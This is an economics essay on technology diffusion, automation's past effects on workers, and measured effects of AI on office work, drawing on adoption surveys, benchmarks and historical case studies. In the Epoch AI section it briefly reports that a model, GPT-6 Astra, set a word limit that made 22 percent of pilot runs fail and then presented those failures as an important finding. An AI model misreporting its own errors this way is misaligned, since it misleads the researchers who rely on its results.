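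Alabama's farmers adopted hybrid corn late mainly because nobody sold a good hybrid for their region. Tractors also spread slowly. They went on sale in 1910 and their price fell most sharply before 1920, but farmers adopted them fastest between 1935 and 1948. Stokey cites a study by Manuelli and Seshadri that attributes the later surge to rising farm wages, which made a labour-saving machine worth buying.

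Edwin Mansfield applied Griliches's method to twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. On average, an innovation took 7.8 years to reach half of the large firms in its industry, with a range from under one year to 15. Firms moved faster when the innovation was more profitable and slower when it cost a lot relative to their assets. A firm can rent a language model by the month, so the low initial cost should speed adoption.

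### What an early reading can tell

Griliches could see roughly where each of his curves levelled off because he fitted them when most of the switch was over, but a forecaster at the start of a curve can't. Suppose 2 percent of firms use a technology today and a survey two years later finds 4 percent. The table extends the logistic curve through those two readings for different ceilings and shows how the results change if the second reading is off by one percentage point.

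| Ceiling | Second reading | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 17% | 20% |
| 50% | 4% | 31% | 49% |
| 100% | 4% | 42% | 96% |
| 100% | 3% | 14% | 57% |
| 100% | 5% | 70% | over 99% |

The first three curves pass through the same two points. An ordinary survey error of one percentage point moves the ten-year forecast up or down by 28 percentage points.

### From invention to arrival

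Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries after their invention. The average lag was 45 years, but a few very long lags pull that figure up. A 2008 version of the paper put the mean at 47 years and the median at 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. This trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

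Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended earlier work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
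| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have shortened, but the newest figures exaggerate the change. The 4G figure counts people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, and the data end in 2023, so they cannot show a lag of more than 14 years. Solar power and electric cars also took much longer to be adopted than computers, which were invented in the same period. The lags of 41 and 45 years are not forecasts for American firms, since rich countries typically adopted new technologies decades before the global average.

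A technology can also arrive quickly and then get little use. *If Technology Has Arrived* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries have converged over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they use the technologies has widened. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use a technology about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, though the gap has closed for mobile networks.

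### Three measures of AI adoption

Almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. So for some years, the share of farmers who had tried it was well above the share of corn acreage planted with it. Survey estimates of AI adoption differ in the same way, depending on whether they count people who have tried it, firms that use it, or work done with it.

Adoption rates are highest when surveys count people. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of US employees said in the third quarter of 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

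The main source on adoption by firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks about the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share of firms using AI to produce goods and services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. Because the wording changed, joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share on the new question rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the same survey that the share reached 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250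 employees.

The share of work done with AI is much smaller than the share of firms that use it. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated from surveys that US workers spent 5.7 percent of their hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent nine months earlier. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI and that more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but the executives averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

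| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| US employees who use it daily | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| US working hours spent using generative AI | 5.7% | August 2025 |

According to Census data, the 18 percent of firms that used AI in late 2025 employed 32 percent of workers. But those firms used it for only a few of their tasks, and only some of the time. A law firm that reviews one contract in five with AI counts as a user, although it reviews the other four without it. A growth model needs the share of work done with AI, so Korinek and colleagues don't use the Census figure directly. They set the diffusion share, the part of the work AI can affect for which people use it, at 10 percent.

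If the firms using AI do 32 percent of the work that AI can affect, a diffusion share of 10 percent means they use AI for a little under a third of their portion. Adjusting downward from 32 percent is clearly right, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement. The model multiplies 10 percent by the 14 percent of all work that AI can affect, which gives its starting figure of 1.4 percent of all work. Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate is four times as high because it counts all the time people spend using AI, whereas Korinek and colleagues count assistance at half weight and leave out tasks with little AI use.

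The diffusion share in their three scenarios starts at 10 percent in mid-2026 and follows logistic curves to 20, 40 or 60 percent at the start of 2030. The slopes are about 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74, so a rise from 12 to 88 percent would take roughly 17, 8 or 5 years. The logistic shape is an assumption. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread along such a curve when diffusion is measured by how intensively people use them.

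The Census figures aren't enough to determine which slope is right. On a logistic curve fitted to the 17.3 and 24.6 percent readings, 71 percent of firms would use AI by autumn 2030 if adoption can eventually reach 100 percent, and 39 percent would if it levels off at 40 percent. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 in which AI use at large companies seemed to be slowing down. Measured by the broader question, large companies' use has risen steadily since February 2026.

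### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known case for slow adoption in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They class AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. A better model speeds up the first step at once but may do little for the last.

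Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospital use. Such failures give hospitals good reason to test a new system on their own patients before relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to reports of record-breaking adoption by noting that people spend only a small share of their working hours using AI.

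In November 2026, they restated this position with Rishi Bommasani in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Their dispute with those who expect explosive growth is therefore mainly about the effects of capable AI, rather than how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues found the same among the experts they surveyed, who disagreed about the economy in 2050 mostly because they expected very capable AI to have different effects, and less because they expected it to arrive at different times.

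The low share of working hours is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is an early measurement and grew by almost 40 percent in nine months. The sepsis tool is better evidence, but most office work carries much smaller risks than intensive care.

### The case for fast adoption

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, that firms could adopt AI quickly. He expects AI systems that a company can take on like remote employees. They would read the company's messages, use its software and work alone on a project for weeks. Weaker systems take a lot of effort to fit into a business, so firms might make little use of them and then adopt the remote worker suddenly. People who expect fast adoption usually add that AI needs no new wires or roads and can help to install itself.

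Firms can use AI over the existing internet, which removes a delay that held back electricity and the telephone. A clinic can open an account in a morning, without buying equipment. This helps explain why so many people have tried AI. But connecting to an AI model does not give the model access to the clinic's records, which may be spread across several incompatible systems, and privacy law limits who may see them. The connection also does not determine who checks the model's diagnoses or who pays if one is wrong.

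Comparing an AI system to a remote employee answers more of these objections. Companies already know how to give a new recruit a password, a manager and limited access to files, and they are generally already liable for mistakes their staff make at work. AI systems still differ from employees in that the law often requires a licensed person to sign an audit or a prescription, and a faulty system can repeat one mistake in thousands of files before anyone notices.

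How much checking a firm needs depends on how often AI is wrong and what a mistake costs. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $100 to settle an insurance claim, and the clerk gets 1 percent of claims wrong, at a cost of $10,000 each. The average cost is then $200 per claim. An AI system does the same work for $1, and a person can check its answer for $30, catching half of the mistakes.

| AI's error rate | Clerk | AI alone | AI with a person checking |
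|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $501 | $281 |
| 2% | $200 | $201 | $131 |
| 0.5% | $200 | $51 | $56 |

At a 5 percent error rate, the insurer keeps the clerk, even though AI does the work for a hundredth of the price. It switches to AI with checks when the error rate falls below about 3.4 percent, and stops checking below 0.6 percent. If a mistake cost only $1,000, it would use AI without checks even at 5 percent. Adoption can therefore stay low for years while AI improves and then rise quickly, as Aschenbrenner expects, but different kinds of work will reach that point at different times. The insurer also has to measure the error rate on its own claims, which takes thousands of claims when the rate is as low as 0.6 percent.

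Work that a computer can check, such as much of programming, should change first. Even in programming, most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed human help in October 2026.

AI can help firms install it by writing the software that connects old systems, converting records and drafting new procedures. This is an advantage over the electric motor, which could not help redesign a factory. But AI can't authorise its own access to files or agree new terms with an insurer's regulator. Suppose an installation takes 12 months of technical work followed by 12 months of approvals and negotiation. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the total falls from 24 months to about 13.

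New firms can avoid much of this delay because they have no old systems to replace. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more. But new firms have to win customers from older ones. If they start with 2 percent of a market and their sales double every two years relative to older firms' sales, they need about 11 years to reach half the market.

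## What earlier automation did to workers

Automation can eliminate an occupation without reducing total employment. Many workers can also lose their jobs even if the number of people employed in their occupation stays the same. Most studies of past automation measure only some of these outcomes, so a good result for the whole economy may hide large losses for particular workers.

### Displacement, demand and new tasks

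In the task model, automation changes the demand for workers in three ways. Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks to handle claims:

- *Displacement.* Software takes over 40 percent of the work, so 60 clerks can handle the same number of claims.
- *Higher demand.* Claims now cost less to handle, so the insurer cuts its premiums. It sells 25 percent more policies and needs 75 clerks.
- *New tasks.* Digital records make patterns of fraud easier to spot, and the insurer hires 15 people to investigate them.

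The insurer ends up with 90 employees, ten fewer than before, but 25 clerks lose their jobs if it hires the investigators from outside. Total employment then depends on whether other firms hire the people it lets go.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated the size of displacement and new tasks in the United States. No agency counts tasks, so they inferred the changes from each industry's labour share. That share can change because tasks move between people and machines, or because labour becomes more or less expensive relative to capital. They subtracted the effect of relative prices:

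change in task content = change in labour share − (1 − σ) × capital share × rise in labour's relative cost

All changes are percentages, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, is set at 0.8. Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent, a drop of 5 percent, while labour's cost relative to capital rises by 10 percent. The higher cost alone would have raised the labour share by (1 − 0.8) × 0.4 × 10, or 0.8 percent, so task content has moved against labour by 5.8 percent.

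Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated this calculation over five-year periods. They counted a move against labour in an industry as displacement and a move in labour's favour as new tasks, then added up the results across industries.

| Effect on labour demand (percent a year) | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Net effect | −0.01 | −0.35 |

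New tasks made up for nearly all displacement before 1987. Afterwards they made up for half of it, the same ratio as in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. Over 30 years, the net loss adds up to about 10 percent of labour demand, meaning total pay, not the number of jobs. US employment still grew by about 40 million between 1987 and 2017.

If an industry automates some tasks and creates others within the same five years, the method records only the difference, so both effects are probably larger than the table shows. A more serious problem is that the labour share also falls when firms gain market power and raise their prices, and the method would count that fall as displacement. The evidence for a shift against labour after 1987 is therefore stronger than the evidence that automation caused it.

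### Telephone operators

In 1920, connecting telephone calls was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators linked lines by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves by sending pulses to switching equipment at the exchange. AT&T, then the country's largest employer, needed two or three years to prepare an exchange for dialling, but the changeover took only a few minutes.

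Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched to dial telephone service at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Their main comparison uses census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people. By 1940, 261 of those cities had switched.

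The number of young women working as telephone operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after the switch to automatic exchanges. Nationally, the occupation shrank much later, because the telephone network was growing. Telephone companies employed 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The remaining work, such as long-distance and emergency calls, required more experience, and the share of operators who were women under 26 fell from about two thirds to little more than a quarter.

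To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow women who often changed their names when they married. They matched census records to family trees on a genealogy website and traced about 27,500 operators over ten years. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. The switch had these effects a decade later:

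- Operators were 8 percentage points less likely to be in the same job, about a third below the usual rate.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all.
- Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

High turnover among operators probably reduced these effects. Up to 40 percent left each year, many of them to marry. The turnover also meant that the loss of entry-level jobs affected many more young women than were working as operators at any one time.

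Employment among later groups of young women appears not to have fallen. Operator jobs for white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell by 0.66 percent of that group's population, but the share of the group in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.8 points to a gain of about 0.9, so the data can't rule out that employment fell by as much as the number of operator jobs.

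Among young women with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points, and the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points. The secretarial jobs paid about as much as telephone work, but the restaurant jobs, which the youngest women were more likely to take, paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, though their data might not show a change of up to 10 percent.

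New kinds of work are a better explanation for the recovery than cheaper telephone service. Companies usually raised their rates when they introduced dialling, so lower prices can't explain it. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a medical stenographer to take notes on patients. The recovery depended on employers having reason to hire. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch to dialling. Telephone work made up only about 2 percent of young women's jobs, a much smaller share than AI might affect.

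### Bank tellers

Cash machines are the usual example of automation that did not reduce employment. An American bank first installed one in 1969, and in 2011 President Obama cited them as a technology that let businesses manage with fewer workers. But *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) found that the number of tellers had not fallen. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers from 500,000 to 527,000 (Econlife, 2015).

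ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent, according to an article quoted by the forum commenter paxys. Two thirds as many tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches gives 93 percent of the original number of tellers, so the new branches offset most, but not quite all, of the loss in teller jobs.

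Cash machines were only one reason for the new branches. Many states were also relaxing their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, so banks would have opened some of the new ones anyway (Conversable Economist, 2015). Tellers also began to spend less time handling cash and more time helping customers with financial problems.

The number of tellers was stable while total US employment grew by about 27 percent between 1985 and 2002, so tellers' share of all jobs fell by about a sixth.

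The number of tellers has since fallen substantially. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, puts the 2010 figure at nearly 600,000, which would make the decline more than 40 percent. The sources probably count tellers differently.

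The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes much of the decline in teller jobs to online banking, such as depositing a cheque by photographing it with a phone. Cash machines had made it cheaper to serve customers in branches, and the resulting rise in demand for branches protected tellers until customers could bank on their phones instead.

None of these counts track individual tellers. Fortune (2026) argues that cash machines threatened a mid-career teller of the 1980s much less than many forecasts implied, which is plausible because the total number of tellers held steady. Even now that teller jobs are declining, banks can make most of the cuts by not replacing people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a net loss of about 4,500 teller jobs a year but 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who leave. The decline also hurts people looking for a first job in banking,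 since the Burning Glass Institute finds that teller job postings have fallen by almost two thirds.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane explained that the tasks computers had taken over were routine. A *routine* task follows rules that a programmer can write down completely, such as adding up a column of figures or sorting records by date. A *non-routine* task is one that people can do without being able to state all the rules, such as persuading a customer or driving a lorry through traffic. Routine tasks can be mental or physical, so they occur in both office and factory work.

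Autor, Levy and Murnane compared official descriptions of US jobs from 1960 to 1998 and found that industries that adopted computers faster shifted more from routine tasks to non-routine mental ones. They estimated that this shift could explain 60 percent of the rise in demand for college graduates relative to other workers between 1970 and 1998.

Much clerical work was routine in this sense. Quartz quotes Autor's view that telephone operators, typists and bookkeepers needed to read, write and calculate, but mostly followed rules and used little judgement, which made their work "perhaps uniquely vulnerable" to later machines. The loss of such jobs also seems to have hurt pay. Autor (2024) points out in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* that real wages of workers without a college education fell after 1980 even though their share of the workforce was shrinking. A smaller supply of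 workers would normally raise their wages, so demand for them must have fallen faster than supply.

Machine learning weakens the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks because a system can work out its own rules from examples. Nobody has to write down what makes a contract clause ambiguous if a model can learn it from thousands of contracts. Autor, Levy and Murnane listed legal writing and medical diagnosis as non-routine tasks, and AI can now do parts of both. The distinction still helps explain what happened before about 2010, but it is a poor guide to which office tasks are safe from AI.

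### Expert and inexpert tasks

The routine-task theory also does not explain why average pay rose in many occupations that shrank as they lost routine tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this by distinguishing automation that removes the part of a job that needs expertise from automation that removes the rest.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends a quarter of the day copying figures, which almost anyone could do, and the rest tracking down errors, which takes training. If software does the copying, three bookkeepers can do the work of four. Only trained people can do the remaining work, so pay rises, and employment falls unless demand grows enough. If software instead tracks down the errors, the work also becomes cheaper, but many more people qualify for the job, so employment tends to rise and pay tends to stay flat or fall. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) set out the same two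 cases for an occupation that loses 25 percent of its tasks.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical occupations that computers changed in opposite ways. Computers took over much of accounting clerks' routine recording and arithmetic, leaving them the tasks that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept simpler ones, such as counting and stocking goods. The last column of the table shows the change in wages multiplied by the change in employment.

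| Occupation | Wages | Employment | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% | +139% |

The growth of warehouses and online shopping probably created many of the inventory jobs, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of computers. Autor and Thompson's stronger evidence comes from how the tasks in US occupations changed over four decades. They score how much expertise each task needs from the wording of its official description, assuming that descriptions of expert tasks use more specialised vocabulary. Across occupations, losing inexpert tasks raised pay and reduced employment, and losing expert tasks had the opposite effects.

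Average pay in an occupation can rise without anyone in it getting a raise. If an office employs two clerks at $15 an hour and one at $30, the average is $20. If the two lower-paid clerks lose their jobs, the average rises to $30. The accounting clerks of 1980 may therefore have done much worse than the 39 percent figure suggests.

### New kinds of work

"New Frontiers", a 2024 paper by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, used official lists of job titles to measure new work. It estimates that about 60 percent of US workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Until about 1980, new titles appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and office work. Since then, they have appeared mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

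The 60 percent figure does not mean that most of the jobs of 1940 disappeared. US employment grew from under 50 million in 1940 to about 156 million in 2018, so the 40 percent of workers with old titles numbered about 62 million, more than everyone employed in 1940. A new title may also describe a familiar task in a new setting. Feigenbaum and Gross note that many new titles, such as "medical stenographer", are specialised versions of older ones.

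A newer estimate by the same four economists is much lower. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of US workers were in jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. The later starting date explains part of the difference, but the studies probably also count new work differently. If they counted it the same way, jobs introduced between 1940 and 1970 would have to employ about 42 percent of today's workers, which seems high.

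New work tends to pay more than existing work because it requires expertise that few people have yet. Displaced workers may find the new jobs hard to get for the same reason. Someone who loses a typing job at 55 gains little from firms hiring data analysts, even when the new jobs outnumber the old ones.

### Engels' pause

Employment can also recover long before pay does. The economic historian Robert Allen named the early decades of British industrialisation "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. The table shows Allen's 2009 estimates.

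| | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

By Allen's figures, British wages fell about 23 percent behind output per worker between 1780 and 1840. They then grew faster than output per worker, but were still about 10 percent behind in 1900. Allen argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce, so profits rose at the expense of wages. Factory owners saved and invested much of those profits, and wages grew faster once workers had more equipment to use.

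Economic historians disagree about the figures in both columns. Allen used Charles Feinstein's wage and price data, while Gregory Clark used different prices and found that real wages grew faster, which makes the pause in wage growth less pronounced. Incomes from this period are hard to measure because many people worked irregular hours or earned part of their living at home.

How far wages appear to lag behind productivity depends heavily on which prices are used to adjust them. Suppose a spinner's output doubles and the price of yarn halves, while the spinner's wage and the price of bread stay the same. The wage buys no more bread than before, but it is still the same share of what the mill earns from the yarn. In a later paper, Crafts argued that something like this happened in Britain. Wages bought little more of what workers consumed, but they kept up with productivity when he measured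 them in the prices of what workers produced. Labour's share of income therefore changed little. On this view, workers' living standards lagged behind output, but not mainly because profits took a larger share.

Average wages are also a poor measure of how the workers replaced by machines fared. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and about 43,000 in 1850, and their earnings fell sharply as power looms spread. A weaver who was 30 in 1820 would have been 50 when average wages began to catch up.

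## Measured effects of AI on cognitive work

For AI to affect the economy, a system has to be able to do a task, people have to finish the task faster with it, and firms have to turn the time saved into more or cheaper products. Employment and national productivity usually change last. Researchers have taken measurements at every step, and so far the effects mostly get smaller from one step to the next.

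### Tests built from paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test based on work that clients have paid for, whereas most AI tests consist of questions written for the purpose. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and include floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average cost was $632.60. Human experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and a project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

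When the test launched in late 2025, the best system automated 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that increase came from a better set-up. The early systems could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second AI agent criticise its drafts. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the current figure is probably higher.

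Suppose a client tries AI on every project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If the projects AI completes would otherwise have cost the average price of $632.60, a success rate of 15.8 percent saves an average of about $100 in freelance fees per project. The client saves money overall only if each attempt, including the time spent checking it, costs less than that.

Checking the work also takes skill. On one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A client would have to open the 3D file to notice. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried in place of people passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas the human judges passed 6.25 percent.

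AI does much better on GDPval, an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports a win rate of 70.9 percent against industry professionals in December 2025. AI probably does worse on the freelance test because many freelance projects require design software that it still operates poorly.

The latest models have no official GDPval score. OpenAI published none for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version of the test. A gap of that size means Astra would win about 44 percent of direct comparisons with the older model. Astra also took about half as many steps per task, which may explain its lower score.

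### What the tests leave out of a job

The freelance test covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes physical work, projects that need direct contact with the client, and projects whose results take months to judge. Both tests also give the AI a clear brief and all the files it needs. Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions, though they expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness.

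To test AI on work closer to a real job, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own staff's tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information themselves, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

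A partly correct result can be worth little if someone who knows the subject has to find the errors before anyone can use it. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their word limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

Newer models did not change the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for employees. Epoch removed one task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will understate progress, but the example also shows how AI can automate a job one task at a time while the employee stays.

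Scores on harder professional work are lower. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on work in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12 percent. The tasks were chosen to be at the limit of what AI can do, so the score is a poor guide to ordinary office jobs.

The freelance results also weaken one common way of forecasting automation. Some researchers track how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete, and extend the trend to longer jobs. That works fairly well for programming. In the freelance projects, however, AI was no less successful at jobs that took people longer. In minutes, it could finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but it failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. The trend in programming therefore can't show when AI will be able to do other remote work.

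### Proofs of open conjectures

AI's results in mathematics are far ahead of its results in office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. In October 2026, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as described in OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The problem concerns which calculations computers can do efficiently and had been open since the late 1970s.

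These proofs show that AI can do more than easy thinking. They are weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because mathematical questions are precise and a computer can often check the answers. In early October, an unreleased OpenAI model produced solutions or partial progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in "New Math from OpenAI" that the company had given the model about 4,000. Mathematicians can benefit from a success rate of about 9 percent because the failures use only computing time. An insurer couldn't use a system that settled 9 percent of claims correctly unless it had an inexpensive way to identify those claims.

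AI ability also varies between fields that look similar. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined measure of mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

### Programmers who write twice as much

AI's effects on cognitive work are easiest to study in software, because every change to a program leaves a dated record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes within a year. The average developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

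AI caused only part of that increase. Developers started using AI at different times, so the study could compare each person's output before and after they started with that of colleagues whose use had not changed, though the estimated effect depends heavily on this comparison.

| Comparison | Code changes per developer |
|---|---|
| Whole company, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times |
| Each developer before and after starting to use AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 times |
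| The same, without changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 times |
| Average effect after starting, compared only with developers who had not yet started | 1.14 to 1.18 times |

He and his colleagues use 1.46 as their main estimate. They argue that the last row is too low because its methods count the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as an effect of calendar time rather than of AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But developers chose how much to use AI, and the most productive may have chosen to use it most.

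The developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered more. AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Other firms would probably see smaller gains than this company, because most large companies depend on old code and this one gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools.

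Checking the code became a weak link. Code changes grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. In response, the company handed much of the checking to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and more of those reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, though some faults take years to appear.

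The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026 in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?".

The weak-link model can account for a gap of this size. Suppose coding makes up 36 percent of the cost of producing a release, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else is 0.5. If coding output becomes 2.8 times as large and the rest stays the same, total output rises by a factor of:

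1 / (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.30

The other 64 percent would be work such as deciding what to build, testing it and talking to customers. This is only one possible explanation, since developers may also have used AI to start many projects they never finished, or to put more features into each release. The weak demand for downloads suggests a further limit, because users have only so much time to try new programs, however easy the programs are to write.

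### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment is a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. As Karger and colleagues summarise it, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other work after generative AI spread, while older workers were little affected. Because the fall is relative, it doesn't mean that 13 percent of these young workers lost their jobs. A 6 percent fall in exposed occupations and an 8 percent rise elsewhere would give the same figure. Firms could also cause the whole change by hiring fewer graduates, without laying anyone off.

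Pay in the occupations exposed to AI rose while employment fell. The same happened to accounting clerks when computers took over the simpler part of their work, so firms may now be giving AI the tasks they used to give beginners. Average pay would also rise if firms simply employed fewer low-paid juniors.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, where they could also see which firms used generative AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect larger declines at firms that used it more, but they found no such link. This is the strongest evidence against AI being the cause, but it isn't conclusive, because a firm that doesn't use AI may still stop hiring if it expects to need fewer people soon or is losing customers to rivals that use it.

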